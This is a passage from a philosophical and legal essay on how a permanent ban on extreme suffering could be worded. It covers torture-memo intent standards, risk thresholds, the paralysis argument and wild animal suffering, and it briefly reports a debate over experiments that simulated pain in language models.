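The memo first raised the threshold. Yoo and Bybee concluded that pain is severe only if it is as intense as the pain of a serious condition such as "death, organ failure, or serious impairment of body functions". Hathaway, Nowlan and Spiegel, in *Tortured Reasoning*, trace this definition to American laws about emergency medical care, including one on paying for the treatment of foreigners. Those laws were written to define a medical emergency, not to measure pain. Organ failure is also a poor measure of pain, since kidneys can fail almost painlessly and cluster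 headaches cause extreme pain without damaging any organ.

The memo then narrowed the mental element by requiring that severe pain be the defendant's "precise objective". Under this standard, a defendant who knew that severe pain would result but had another objective lacked the required intent, even if he had not acted in good faith. Hathaway and her co-authors read the standard as allowing someone who caused severe pain while extracting information to say that the pain was merely incidental.

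A test that excuses people who have a further objective is narrower than double effect, which counts harm as intended when it is chosen as a means. The test also fits badly with the Convention against Torture. Nearly everyone who tortures for one of the purposes in Article 1 wants something besides the pain, so the test could excuse the interrogators the treaty describes.

The memo also argued that the statute would be unconstitutional if it interfered with interrogations the president ordered as commander in chief, and that necessity or self-defence might excuse an interrogator who broke it. A companion memo of the same date, to the CIA's acting general counsel, approved waterboarding and other methods for one prisoner.

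The main memo leaked in 2004 and drew intense criticism. On 30 December that year, Daniel Levin, then acting head of the office, issued a replacement that superseded it entirely. Levin declined to define "specific intent" precisely. He wrote that, because the president had directed the country not to torture, it would be wrong to approve conduct that might otherwise be torture by parsing the intent element. However, he added in a footnote that the office's earlier conclusions about the treatment of detainees would be the same under the new standard. President Obama revoked the memos by executive order on 22 January 2009.

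A few lawyers brought this about by reinterpreting two phrases, without any amendment to the Convention or the statute, and the next administration had the power to undo it. Under a permanent rule, the stored AGI in MacAskill's sketch could reject such a memo, but if its makers had built in the "precise objective" test by mistake, no later president could revoke it.

### Knowing infliction for a forbidden purpose

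Hathaway and colleagues accept that torture requires specific intent, but argue that the memo applied this requirement to the wrong element of the crime. On their reading, the accused must knowingly inflict severe pain or suffering, and must do so for a forbidden purpose. The specific intent lies in that purpose, so prosecutors don't have to prove that the accused wanted to cause the pain.

They support this by pointing to courts and UN bodies, which rarely look for direct evidence of what a torturer intended. In the complaints it has decided, the UN Committee against Torture has never found it necessary to analyse intent separately from the facts. The tribunal for Rwanda observed that intent is difficult or even impossible to determine directly, so judges may infer it. The European Court of Human Rights held that interrogators who stripped a man, tied his arms behind his back and hung him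 by them could only have done so deliberately. A US appeals court found torture in acts of "extraordinary cruelty and evil" without discussing intent separately.

These cases mostly involved treatment so brutal that intent was the only plausible explanation, so they are better evidence about how to prove intent than about what it is. Still, the proposed reading has the large practical advantage of removing much of the problem of closeness. The interrogator who keeps a prisoner awake for six days knows that the man is suffering terribly, and he does it to get information. Nobody needs to decide whether he aimed at distress, exhaustion or confusion.

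On this reading, the Convention falls between Draft 1 and Draft 2. Like Draft 2, it requires only knowledge of the suffering, but it doesn't apply to the ship's surgeon, whose purpose is to heal.

American immigration law took the opposite approach. In Matter of J-E- (2002), the Board of Immigration Appeals considered whether the United States could deport a man to Haiti, where the authorities held criminal deportees indefinitely in appalling prisons. Holper illustrates the effect with an invented deportee, Jean Etienne, based on a real client. He is HIV-positive and has already served his sentence for a drug offence in the United States. In Haiti he would face an overcrowded, dirty cell with little food or clean water and no access to his medicine.

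The Board decided that this would not be torture. Haitian officials knew how bad the prisons were, but they had not kept them that way to hurt anyone. They wanted to keep offenders off the streets, and the conditions came from poverty and neglect. The Board required a specific intention to cause severe suffering, so the officials' knowledge made no difference.

Holper objects that the Board treated the case as the trial of a torturer, when the question was whether the deportee would be safe. She also points out that American judges have used "specific intent" in several senses. Some mean acting on purpose, some include knowing that the harm is foreseeable, and some include deliberately ignoring that it is. She proposes the second sense.

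Her argument about whose interests are at stake is strong. Someone deciding whether to deport a sick man has good reason to ask what will happen to him, and much less reason to ask what his jailers hope to achieve. But changing the intent test might not have won the case, because Article 1 would still require a forbidden purpose. The officials aimed partly to deter deportees from further crimes, which a judge might call intimidation or ordinary policing, depending on the judge's sympathies.

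### The "AI torture chamber"

Holper wants the law to focus on the victim. In late September 2026, people argued about an act of apparent cruelty that may have had no victim. A programmer using the name "terrafying" used the pain-like signal from Tagliabue and colleagues' study to steer small language models, then put them through a series of "chambers" modelled on horror films. According to Hawking (2026) in *'Torturing' LLMs Is Not Real*, one test is whether a model in pain will press a button that stops the pain but also deletes the model's last saved copy.

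Some critics believed that the models were suffering. Koebler (2026), in *Someone ‘Torturing’ LLMs in a Robot Prison Has Triggered the Dumbest Debate*, quotes a post that called the model's testimony of pain horrendous and therefore urged people to mass-report the project to GitHub, which hosted its code. Koebler calls the project a glorified text adventure game and denies that language models are conscious.

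Other objections don't depend on who is right about that. Cameron Berg, who co-wrote the pain study, condemned the project for producing "vivid distress on purpose". Salvaggio reports that Berg also called it gratuitously cruel and "corrupting", the latter referring to its effect on people. Hawking is sure that no model was hurt and sees nothing unethical in the experiment, but he would be suspicious of anyone who spent their free time on it, because even harmless behaviour can reveal something about a person.

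Nagel's account partly explains this reaction. Someone who turns up the signal until the pleading gets worse is adjusting his behaviour to produce what looks like agony, just as the driver does with the child's arm. But if the model feels nothing, he has inflicted no suffering, and Draft 1 doesn't forbid what he did. Forbidding it would require a ban that covers simulated distress, and such a ban would be hard to keep from also covering novelists, actors and players of violent video games. Disapproval seems enough for most of these cases.

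His case would be different if he believed the model was in agony and carried on for that reason. The law often punishes attempts that could not have succeeded, such as shooting at an empty bed believing someone is asleep in it. A drafter could extend Draft 1 to attempts in the same way. That would protect machines a little even while nobody knew whether they felt anything, but only from people who believed they did.

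### Suffering nobody wants

Hawking mentions in passing that this concern for simulated suffering contrasts with how little people show for humans and animals in real pain. Animals are a particular difficulty for Draft 1. Farmers who crowd hens into cages want cheap eggs. The eggs would cost the same if the hens felt nothing, and most farmers would be glad if that were true. In many countries, workers castrate piglets without anaesthetic to prevent an unpleasant taste in the meat, and castration would work equally well if it didn't hurt.

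Farms inflict some pain deliberately. A worker who uses an electric prod needs the shock to hurt, because the pain makes the cow move, but a brief shock is probably well below the threshold for extreme suffering. The worst and longest suffering on farms, from untreated injuries, disease and confinement, mostly serves no purpose and continues because preventing it costs money.

The doctrine of double effect has a fourth condition, which would require a farmer to show that cheaper meat is a good enough reason for what the animals go through. Draft 1 has no such requirement. It would punish a farmhand who burned one pig for fun, but not an owner who knowingly left ten thousand pigs in agony to save money on vets.

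## Foreseen side effects and risk

Draft 2 forbids anyone to cause extreme suffering knowingly, so it would apply to the pig owner, who knows what his sheds do to the animals. But it would also stop the ship's surgeon, who knows how much the amputation will hurt. Unlike double effect, Draft 2 doesn't let him weigh the pain against the sailor's life, so he would have to let the man die.

Drafters could exempt surgeons by allowing pain that a patient accepts for his own good. That exception wouldn't cover an agent who expects to hurt people but can't ask for their consent because nobody yet knows who they are.

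### Known, statistical and remote victims

The surgeon knows who will suffer, when and from what. A company about to sell a million kettles with a weak handle may know that about a hundred buyers will be horribly scalded but not which ones, so the harm it foresees is statistical. Someone who drives to the shops may set off events that end in a stranger's agony two centuries later, and nobody could trace the connection.

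A rule that covered only known victims would let the company sell its kettles, even though it can be as sure that people will be scalded as the surgeon is that the sailor will feel pain. Few people would excuse the company because it didn't know the buyers' names. But once the rule covers statistical victims, it is hard to leave out remote ones. The driver can also be fairly sure that someone will eventually suffer terribly who would not have if she had stayed at home.

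### The paralysis argument

*The Paralysis Argument* (MacAskill and Mogensen, 2019) uses such chains against people who believe in constraints on doing harm, including those who let large enough benefits override those constraints. The argument has five premises.

1. Ordinary acts change who is later born.
2. The people born as a result go on to harm and benefit many others, and the agent has no reason to expect more benefit than harm.
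3. The reason against doing harm is stronger than the reason against allowing the same harm.
4. The reason against harming someone is stronger than the reason to give someone an equal benefit.
5. These remote effects matter more in total than anything the agent can foresee.

It follows that people should do as little as possible, so that they allow harm rather than do it. MacAskill and Mogensen think this is absurd, and offer that as a reason to doubt premises 3 and 4.

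The first premise depends on how easily a different child could have been conceived. A drive to the shops slightly delays other people on the road. Some of them will conceive a child that day, and a delay of a few milliseconds can change which of about 200 million sperm fertilizes the egg. One short drive may not change any conception, but there is a real risk that it will, and the different person who is born then affects the timing of many other conceptions.

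Those new people will do harm. The average American motorist has three or four accidents in a lifetime, and about three accidents in a thousand are fatal, so roughly one motorist in a hundred will be in a fatal accident. The driver's trip will also prevent accidents, because some dangerous motorists will never be born. To show why this doesn't settle whether the trip is permissible, MacAskill and Mogensen imagine enchanted dice that save someone's life if you roll below the average and otherwise cause someone's death. You get a dollar either way. Most believers in constraints would refuse to roll, and driving to the shops seems much like rolling the dice.

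The fourth premise comes from a case by the philosopher Philippa Foot. You are driving to save five people from the tide, and the only road would take you over someone who can't get out of the way. You should stop, even though driving on would actively benefit five people. Doing good yourself can't be much better than letting it happen, because if you could use a vial of medicine to save one person or leave it for someone else who would save five with it, you should leave it. This answers the objection that sitting at home also means giving up the chance to do good, and that doing good is better than letting it happen.

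Under Draft 2, a driver may not make a trip if she knows it will cause somebody extreme suffering. This problem arises even without premises 3 to 5, which compare the weights of different reasons, because under the draft no reason can outweigh the ban.

### Attempts to escape

James Lenman thinks agents should normally ignore effects that even a conscientious person could not foresee. MacAskill and Mogensen reply that "foreseeable" is hard to define. It can't mean certain, because reckless people are rarely certain of doing harm. It also can't mean more probable than some fixed threshold. Suppose pressing a button gives you a small benefit, and the chance that it kills one person is just below the threshold. If you then learn that the possible death toll is a million, you need to reconsider, even though the probability hasn't changed.

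Someone else's free choice later in the causal chain doesn't remove the agent's responsibility, though some would say it does. An arms dealer who sells to a murderous dictator shares in the murders, even if a competitor would otherwise have made the sale. A long or obscure chain doesn't excuse the agent either. If a magician shows you a box containing millions of mechanisms that nobody understands, and tells you that pressing a button on top will leave a man in the front row dead, you kill him by pressing it.

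A more technical reply is that an act harms someone only if that person would otherwise have been better off. People who exist only because of the driver's trip mostly don't meet this condition, and eventually everyone alive will be one of them. MacAskill and Mogensen respond that this would take hundreds or thousands of years, and that until then the new people will be crashing into others who would have existed anyway.

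It is also unclear whether keeping still avoids doing harm. If an earthquake throws you on top of a stranger and you lie there until she suffocates, you haven't merely let her die. MacAskill and Mogensen admit that they don't know exactly what makes this case special. They doubt that the case helps much, since the alternative to keeping still might be a nearly as unattractive life without plans or intentions.

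### What a ban without balancing can use

MacAskill and Mogensen's own solution is to act for the sake of the distant future. Someone who works to prevent human extinction is aiming at benefits as large as the remote harms, so those harms no longer make her actions wrong. But she must devote her whole life to this work, because a trip to the cinema would still be wrong. This solution fails under Draft 2, since no benefit can justify an exception, and a person who succeeded in making civilization last longer would also cause much of the suffering that happened in the extra time.

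In *The Paralysis of Deontology?* (2021), the philosopher Richard Chappell credits David O'Brien with a different suggestion, that constraints apply only to harm people intend, as an end or a means. The driver would then break no constraint. A ban without balancing could adopt this suggestion, but that would amount to going back to Draft 1.

Chappell suspects that people feel constraints most strongly when the victim is vivid, like someone lying in the road rather than a stranger in the next century. If vividness explains the difference, it is a poor reason to protect only the person in the road. The challenge is fair, but Unruh's reply, *The Constraint Against Doing Harm and Long-Term Consequences* (2023), offers a better explanation. She explores the view that doing harm is no worse than allowing it when the agent's behaviour doesn't raise anybody's risk of harm, judged beforehand. The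 drive is as likely to help any given person in the distant future as to hurt them, but the faulty kettles raise the risk to everyone who buys one.

A drafter could adopt this test by defining "cause" as raising someone's risk. It puts the line between statistical and remote victims, where most people would want it, and it doesn't weigh harms against benefits to other people. Its drawback is that it offsets each person's chance of being harmed against their own chance of being helped. If the enchanted dice are as likely to save each of us as to kill us, the test seems to treat rolling them as no worse than letting someone die.

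MacAskill and Mogensen use a case from Frances Kamm to raise a similar difficulty for a related reply. A town considers buying an ambulance whose computer will run over a pedestrian whenever this is necessary to save a larger number of people on board. The ambulance would improve everyone's chances of survival, yet buying it seems wrong. A defender of the test could accept the purchase, since every resident has reason to want it. But under the same test, a government could adopt a scheme that predictably left a few random citizens in agony if it protected everyone from a slightly greater risk of agony from other sources.

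Unruh's test still leaves a problem with risks to people nearby. The driver slightly raises the risk to a cyclist on her street, even though she probably doesn't raise the risk to anyone in the distant future.

### Absolute rules and uncertain acts

Jackson and Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, ask how an absolute prohibition should apply to acts that may or may not be of the forbidden kind. In their example, a skier is about to kill several people, and you can save them only by shooting him. You don't know whether he is endangering them on purpose, and Jackson and Smith assume that shooting him is absolutely wrong if he isn't. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, sets out three possible rules for such cases and finds a serious fault in each.

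The strictest rule forbids any act that has a chance, however small, of causing the banned kind of suffering. A ban on extreme suffering would then forbid serving tea, since a guest might spill it and be badly burned. Refusing to serve tea also has small risks, so people could hardly do anything without breaking the rule.

The loosest rule forbids only acts that are certain to cause the banned suffering. It could permit even torture with a branding iron, because the victim might faint before the iron touched him, or might have pain asymbolia, a condition in which people feel pain but aren't distressed by it. Almost nothing is completely certain, so the ban would almost never apply.

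The remaining possibility is a cut-off, such as banning only acts with at least a 1 per cent chance of causing extreme suffering. An act with a 0.9 per cent chance would then be judged by the ordinary weighing of harms and benefits. But if the risks of such acts are independent, the chance that at least one causes extreme suffering rises quickly with the number of acts.

| Number of acts at 0.9% each | Chance of at least one case | Expected number of cases |
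|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9% | 0.009 |
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.018 |
| 10 | 8.6% | 0.09 |
| 100 | 60% | 0.9 |
| 500 | 99% | 4.5 |

Each of these acts stays within the rule's limit on risk, but someone who performs a hundred of them will probably cause extreme suffering, a risk far above that limit. If the rule also applies the limit to combinations of acts, it forbids performing all hundred while permitting each one, whatever else the agent does. Huemer thinks this violates a plausible principle, which he calls Two Rights Don't Make a Wrong.

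The settlement of one million has the same structure. Assume for now that creating people counts as causing their later headaches. About one settler in a thousand will have cluster headaches, so each birth carries a 0.1 per cent chance. This is well below the cut-off, so the ban allows parents in the settlement to have children. But the founders are planning all million births, and they expect about 1,000 cases. The chance that there will be none is less than one in 10<sup>434</sup>. Eleven births would be enough to exceed the cut-off, whether the founders planned them or one couple had them.

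### Limiting the total risk

One repair is to apply the cut-off to whole series of acts, so that agents must stop when the combined risk of their acts reaches 1 per cent. Suppose each operation a surgeon performs has a one-in-10,000 chance of leaving the patient in extreme pain. She would have to stop operating after about 100 operations, however skilled she was. If the rule counted all of her hospital's risks together, the hospital might have to close within days.

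Huemer makes the same point about criminal trials. Suppose an absolute ban on punishing the innocent limits total risk to 1 per cent, and courts convict only when the chance of innocence is one in 100,000. After a million convictions, we should expect ten innocent people in prison. The limit would rule out almost any criminal justice system. If each juror instead counted only the risks from her own trials, members of the same jury would need different standards of proof, because some would have used up more of their allowance.

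A limit on the chance of causing harm can forbid even the safest available plan. *Morality Under Risk* (Lee-Stronach, 2018) describes thirty patients who urgently need treatment. Each has a 90 per cent chance of being cured by drug A and harmed by drug B, and a 10 per cent chance of the reverse. If the doctor gives everyone drug A, there is a 96 per cent chance that she will harm someone. Giving some of them drug B instead would raise that chance, yet a limit of 95 per cent forbids giving everyone drug A.

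A limit on total risk is particularly unsuitable for a permanent rule. If civilization had to keep its total risk below 1 per cent over a million years, everyone alive in a given year would together be allowed a risk of about one in 100 million.

### Limiting the risk to each person

Lee-Stronach also discusses a proposal by Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch, who point out that on many views, duties not to harm are owed to individuals. The agent should therefore check the risk to each person, and need not add up the risks to different people. The surgeon could keep operating as long as no single patient faced too great a risk. The founders could also go ahead, because no settler has more than a 0.1 per cent chance of cluster headaches.

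The kettle company, whose buyers each have a one-in-10,000 chance of being scalded, could too. A worse case is a factory whose waste will give 9,000 of the million settlers a disease as painful as torture, though nobody can predict which of them. Each settler faces a 0.9 per cent risk, so a 1 per cent limit allows the factory if its products are valuable enough.

Huemer shows that this can have perverse results. A 10 per cent limit on each person's risk would forbid an act with a 10.1 per cent chance of torturing one particular person. But it could permit picking one of ten groups at random and torturing all million people in it, since nobody would face more than a 10 per cent risk. Draft 1 would forbid that deliberate act, but it doesn't apply to the factory. The proposal also only partly solves the adding-up problem, because one patient may need three treatments whose risks are each acceptable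 but together too high.

### Capping the value of everything else

In *Axiological Absolutism and Risk*, Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019) defend absolute priorities using standard expected utility theory, which multiplies the value of each possible outcome by its probability. They put a ceiling on the total value of lesser goods. In a version from Lee-Stronach's thesis, saving a life is worth 10 units, while each further cured headache adds less than the one before, and their total value never reaches 10. Saving a life for certain is therefore always better than curing any number of headaches. But a 1 per cent chance of saving a life is worth only 0.1, which is less than the value of curing ten thousand headaches, about 5.

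To apply this to the settlement, we can count a case of extreme suffering as −10 and let all ordinary benefits together approach 10 without reaching it. One birth then has an expected harm of 0.01, which the benefits of a single life could easily exceed. The full plan has an expected harm of 10,000, which its benefits could not offset. The founders could not justify a thousand or more births, because at a thousand they expect one case of extreme suffering.

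The parents and the founders thus get opposite answers about the same births, depending on whether we count the births separately or together. Lee-Stronach finds the same problem in giving to charity. If we count each donation separately, a donor does more good by paying in instalments, even though the same number of headaches are cured. If we always count donations together, today's decision depends on every headache the donor has cured before.

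Martin Smith objects in *How to Model Lexical Priority* that the ceiling gives different people's wellbeing different value, since the millionth headache counts for almost nothing. The method also allows exceptions, which is a more serious problem for a ban. An act with a 90 per cent chance of causing extreme suffering has an expected harm of 9, and enough ordinary benefits would outweigh it. No act is certain to cause suffering, so some balancing would be possible in every real case.

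### Ranking options and ignoring small risks

Lee-Stronach's other model has no ceiling. The agent first ranks her options by how much of the graver harm they are expected to cause, and considers lesser matters only to break ties. Smith illustrates the advantage with a doctor who has three drugs for a fatal disease. One has a 20 per cent chance of killing the patient, another a 1 per cent chance, and the third a tiny chance. A doctor who ranks the drugs by expected deaths will choose the safest. If death instead counted as infinitely bad, any chance of it would be infinitely bad too, and all three drugs would rank equally.

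But the same ranking forbids driving to the chemist to get painkillers for a friend's headache, because the trip might kill someone. Smith and Lee-Stronach therefore let the agent ignore risks that are small enough. Lee-Stronach would set the cut-off at whatever level leads to the best decisions when people follow it as a policy, so it can vary with the stakes.

Smith tests the view that agents may ignore very small risks by imagining ten million identical pills, one poisoned and the rest painkillers. If agents may ignore risks below one in five million, you may give your friend one of the pills. But if ten million people each took a different pill, one of them would certainly die. The view also has a logical problem. If we treat each pill your friend might get as a separate outcome, every outcome has a probability of one in ten million, so a rule that ignores outcomes that improbable would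 ignore all of them.

Smith's solution is to ignore abnormal outcomes rather than improbable ones. Getting the poisoned pill is no more abnormal than getting any other pill, so you can't ignore it, but a fatal crash on a short, careful drive may be abnormal enough to ignore. This seems sensible for pills and cars, but a permanent ban would need a definition of "abnormal" that later readers could apply to a genetic disorder affecting one birth in a thousand.

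Probability cut-offs also cause problems when it is uncertain which beings can suffer. *Lexical priority to extreme suffering* (Vinding, 2022) compares a billion small creatures, each with a 10 per cent chance of being capable of extreme suffering, with a million larger ones, each with a 51 per cent chance. A rule that protects only creatures more likely than not to have this capacity would exclude the small ones, even though the expected number that have it is 100 million, compared with 510,000 of the larger ones.

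Ranking by expected amounts avoids that mistake, but it changes what kind of rule the ban is. If agents must minimize extreme suffering whoever causes it, the ban becomes a goal instead of a constraint, and it rules out the settlement unless founding it would prevent at least 1,000 cases elsewhere. If agents must minimize only the suffering they cause themselves, keeping still will often rank first, so the driver faces her original problem again.

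Lee-Stronach accepts that this method doesn't help a theory that forbids certain acts regardless of the alternatives. His defence works for priorities, which compare one option with another. Even for priorities, the ranking method has critics. Stefánsson (2024), in *A trilemma for the lexical utility model of the precautionary principle*, argues that using it for precaution leads to cyclical choices, paralysis, or extreme conclusions from the smallest possible difference in value.

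### Duties of care

A ban could forbid causing extreme suffering by failing to take reasonable care, instead of setting a maximum risk. The kettle company would have to strengthen the handle, and drivers would have to maintain their brakes. This rule handles remote effects well, because a driver can't take precautions against harm she can't predict. It also avoids the adding-up problem, because a surgeon who operates carefully a thousand times has taken care every time.

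The weak point is the word "reasonable". Lee-Stronach complains that standards like this often amount to saying that a risk is permissible if it is acceptable. In practice, people decide whether a precaution is reasonable by comparing its burden with the danger and with the value of what they are trying to do. The founders' surest precaution would be not to found the settlement at all. Whether reasonable care requires that depends on how valuable the settlement is, and Draft 2 was meant to exclude that kind of balancing.

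A drafter could replace "reasonable" with a fixed list of precautions, but new technology would soon make the list obsolete. She could instead require people to use the least dangerous way of achieving their aim, whatever the aim is. That would let the founders go ahead if there were no safer way to settle a million people, and it would let the surgeon amputate a healthy leg to win a bet if he had no less painful way to win it. A workable duty of care therefore requires someone to judge people's aims and keep updating what counts as a sensible precaution, which suits ordinary law better than a rule nobody can repeal.

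## Failing to prevent suffering in wild animals and alien life

A hyena that eats a wildebeest alive breaks none of the drafts, since a rule can bind only those able to follow it. A ranger who watches from her jeep with a loaded rifle may break Draft 4, which forbids people to let preventable extreme suffering happen. Drafts 1 to 3 would allow her to drive on, because she didn't cause the wildebeest's pain or make it worse.

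### Doing harm and allowing it

Most people think that doing harm is harder to justify than allowing it, but philosophers disagree about where the line falls. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doing vs. Allowing Harm*, Philippa Foot drew it by looking at the sequence of events that leads to the harm. An agent does harm if she starts the sequence, or keeps it going when it would otherwise have stopped. She allows harm if she removes a barrier that would have stopped the sequence, or fails to put one in its way. Whether she moves or keeps still doesn't settle which of the two she does. An actor who stays at home on opening night spoils the play by doing nothing. A donor who phones to cancel a payment that would have fed a starving child seems to let the child die, even though she acts.

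Foot thought the distinction between doing and allowing harm mattered because rights against interference are stronger than rights to help. Warren Quinn defended this priority by imagining a man trapped on a road whom others may injure whenever they stand to gain more than he would lose. The man's own wishes would then never settle what happened to his body, which would in effect belong to the community. Frances Howard-Snyder objected that this doesn't explain why rights against interference should take priority, since giving priority to rights over only the upper half of his body would also leave him with some say.

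Fiona Woollard tries to fill the gap with the idea of imposition. Running the man over imposes on what belongs to him, and requiring a stranger to save him imposes on what belongs to her, because she has to use her body or possessions for his sake. In Woollard's view, people's bodies and belongings are truly theirs only if they are protected from both kinds of imposition. That protection requires a constraint against doing harm and a permission to allow it, and Draft 4 removes the permission.

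Woollard's argument works best for people with their own lives to lead. Whether it would also excuse a government, or the enforcing AGI in MacAskill's sketch, is less clear. Robots that spent every hour rescuing animals would sacrifice no personal life, unless they were conscious. Someone drafting the ban could therefore accept Woollard's view that individuals may sometimes leave suffering unprevented and still ask more of institutions, though individuals would have to pay for the robots.

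James Rachels argued in 1975 that the distinction between doing harm and allowing it makes no moral difference in itself. In his example, Smith drowns his young cousin in the bath. Jones goes in to do the same, but finds the boy already unconscious under the water and watches him die. Few people think Jones behaves any better. Quinn answered that the distinction concerns how much justification an act needs, not how bad an unjustified act is. Police need less reason than a neighbour does to enter your home without permission, but if they have no good reason, their break-in is at least as bad as the neighbour's would be.

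### Whether it should matter to the victim

Joe Carlsmith raises a different objection in *Shouldn't it matter to the victim?*. Maria is driving to a hospital and will die unless she gets there soon. In one case, she comes across Wilfred, who is hurt and will die if she doesn't stop. In another, Wilfred is healthy but stuck on a narrow bridge, and she can get across only by running him over. Many people think she may drive past him in the first case but must not run him over in the second.

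Carlsmith asks what Maria would be dying for. Wilfred loses everything whether he is killed or allowed to die, and he has no reason to hope for one over the other. If the difference is important enough for Maria to die for, it should be important to Wilfred too. A defender of the distinction can reply that Wilfred just has a stronger claim against being killed, whether or not he has reason to care. Carlsmith finds this alienating, because such a claim wouldn't reflect anyone's actual concerns. His objection applies equally to the wildebeest, which gains nothing from the fact that the ranger didn't start the attack.

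Carlsmith objects only to the view that the distinction matters in itself. There are still practical reasons for it, such as dividing up responsibility or having rules that people can enforce. Those reasons are enough for a legal ban, so accepting his objection doesn't require moving from Draft 2 to Draft 4. But practical reasons depend on what people can know and do at the time, and a permanent rule would still be in force long after those things had changed.

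### A duty with no natural end

Someone asleep obeys a ban on causing suffering, but she may be breaking Draft 4 if she could have got up and stopped somebody's agony. After she has dealt with one case, there will be another. A single act of torture breaches Draft 1 once, but every person who could have stopped it breaches Draft 4.

Because the duty covers only "preventable" suffering, it grows with people's abilities. A medieval fisherman could do nothing for a seal starving in the Antarctic, and the duty would have required almost nothing of him. David Pearce (2025), in *Darwinian Hellworlds and Cosmic Rescue Missions*, predicts that AI will soon be able to watch and manage every cubic metre of the planet. If he is right, very little agony on Earth will count as unpreventable, and the duty will require people to take complete control of nature.

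### How bad wild lives are

How much that takeover would involve depends partly on what wild animals' lives are like. Many species, including most fish and insects, produce hundreds or even millions of young and give them little care. Biologists call these species r-selected. In a stable population, only about two of a pair's young survive to replace them.

In 1995 the economist Yew-Kwang Ng inferred that suffering probably exceeds enjoyment in nature. He presumed that an animal that dies before mating suffers more than it enjoys life, and he supported this with a model of evolution in which animals that breed feel enjoyment and animals that fail to breed suffer. Both feelings use biological resources, and each extra unit of resources produces less extra feeling than the one before. When many animals fail for each one that succeeds, suffering uses more resources in total, so natural selection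 favours making each failure hurt less. Ng thought that this reduction would never be large enough to offset the number of failures.

*Does suffering dominate enjoyment in the animal kingdom?* (Groff and Ng, 2019) acknowledges that this was a mistake. Ng's conclusion follows if the square of the function relating resources to feeling also has diminishing returns, which is a stricter condition. The table applies the model to a species with 100 failures for every success, where feeling grows as some power of the resources spent on it. Groff and Ng's counterexample uses the power 3/4.

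| Power | Enjoyment in one success, compared with suffering in one failure | Totals across the species |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 10 times | 10 times as much suffering as enjoyment |
| 1/2 | 100 times | Equal |
| 2/3 | 10,000 times | 100 times as much enjoyment as suffering |
| 3/4 | 1,000,000 times | 10,000 times as much enjoyment as suffering |

Nobody knows which row is closest to the truth, or whether feeling follows a power law at all. Groff and Ng conclude that evolutionary theory alone gives no reason to expect more suffering than enjoyment, or the reverse.

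Browning and Veit (2023), in *Positive Wild Animal Welfare*, complain that people still cite the 1995 model as proof. They think many wild lives may be good. Animals feel the pleasure of eating as well as the discomfort of hunger, and they may also enjoy play, exploring, warmth, company, and perhaps simply being alive. Browning and Veit doubt that prey animals live in constant fear, because chronic stress damages the body and natural selection should limit it.

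Browning and Veit also point out that even if most animals have bad lives, suffering may not exceed pleasure, because the unlucky ones die so young. They borrow Oscar Horta's example of a cod that lays two million eggs. Suppose that one egg in ten hatches, that a hatchling counts for a tenth as much as an adult because it may be barely sentient, and that each suffers as intensely as possible for ten seconds before it dies. Weighted this way, their suffering adds up to about 2.3 days. Two survivors live for 16 years each. If their lives are only just pleasant, at a thousandth of that intensity, their pleasure still comes to about five times the suffering (Browning and Veit report more than eight times, but their own figures give five). A minute of suffering for each hatchling instead of ten seconds would reverse the result, and they say that only measurement can settle the question.

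### When only extreme suffering counts

Draft 4 doesn't weigh the adult cods' pleasant years against the hatchlings' suffering. The only test is whether the hatchlings' last ten seconds are above the threshold, so the meaning of "a tenth" is crucial. Horta meant a one-in-ten chance that a hatchling is sentient, so we should expect 20,000 of them to die in agony. Browning and Veit suggest that it could also mean that each hatchling feels a tenth as much as an adult, so perhaps none of them reaches the threshold. The sum is the same on both readings, but Draft 4 would require somebody to act on the first and possibly not on the second.

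Being eaten alive looks like a clear case of extreme suffering. The philosopher Jeff McMahan writes that it can take a quarter of an hour or more, and Welfare Footprint's most severe category is pain that people can tolerate only for seconds. But Browning and Veit note that most predators kill quickly, because prey that stays alive may escape. Shock may also dull the pain. The explorer David Livingstone remembered feeling dreamy while a lion held him, and rats exposed to a cat become less sensitive to pain, an effect that an opioid-blocking drug reverses. Other people who survived attacks report extreme pain and terror, so it would be rash to assume that prey usually feel little.

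Starvation lasts for days or weeks but is probably less intense at any one moment than being killed by hyenas, so it might be disabling without being excruciating. A high intensity threshold could then require people to rescue a wildebeest from hyenas but not to save a whole herd from starving in a drought, even though the drought may well be worse for each animal. If the threshold also took account of duration, starvation would be more likely to meet it, which could bring many more animals under the ban.

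The surest way to prevent agony among wild animals is to have no wild animals. Some writers have considered clearing habitats on the assumption that most wild lives are bad. Draft 4 would favor doing so even if nearly all wild lives were good, because it gives a good life no weight against a terrible death. Browning and Veit argue that it is better to remove the causes of suffering than the animals that suffer, since that preserves good lives. Draft 4 would need an extra clause to include that preference.

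### The case for intervening

Most arguments for helping wild animals start from people's existing beliefs about helping each other. According to a review of Horta's book *Making a Stand for Animals*, he argues that rich countries should fight disease in poor countries whether or not they caused it, and that it would be speciesist to deny wild animals the same concern. European governments already vaccinate foxes against rabies to protect people, but Horta would vaccinate wild animals for their own sake. Moen (2016) similarly argues in *The ethics of wild animal suffering* that anyone who accepts duties towards humans harmed by nature, and who rejects the idea that only humans matter, has duties towards wild animals too.

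This is a strong argument for some duty to help, but not for an unlimited one, because few people think they owe unlimited help to distant humans.

Kyle Johannsen would go further than vaccines by using gene drives, which spread an edited gene through a population faster than ordinary inheritance would, so that r-selected animals have fewer young. He cites a study of wall lizards in which only 48 of 194 reached maturity. Pearce would edit predators so that they could live on plants. He would also give animals milder versions of SCN9A, a gene he describes as a volume knob for pain. This last idea suits a ban on extreme suffering particularly well because it reduces the worst pain without removing any animals, though an animal that feels less pain may also be worse at avoiding injury.

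### Ignorance, sovereignty and wildness

Delon and Purves (2018), in *Wild Animal Suffering is Intractable*, accept that suffering gives people a reason to prevent it. They note that everyone in the debate also agrees that nobody should intervene without good grounds to think it won't make things worse. They argue that large-scale schemes fail this test. An ecosystem can absorb some disturbance and then shift abruptly into a different state, and which state it ends up in depends on its history. Having fewer species, or fewer levels in the food chain, makes such shifts more likely and harder to predict. A scheme to remove predation would therefore make its own effects harder to foresee. Gene drives work only in species that reproduce sexually, natural selection may undo them, and in long-lived animals they could take centuries.

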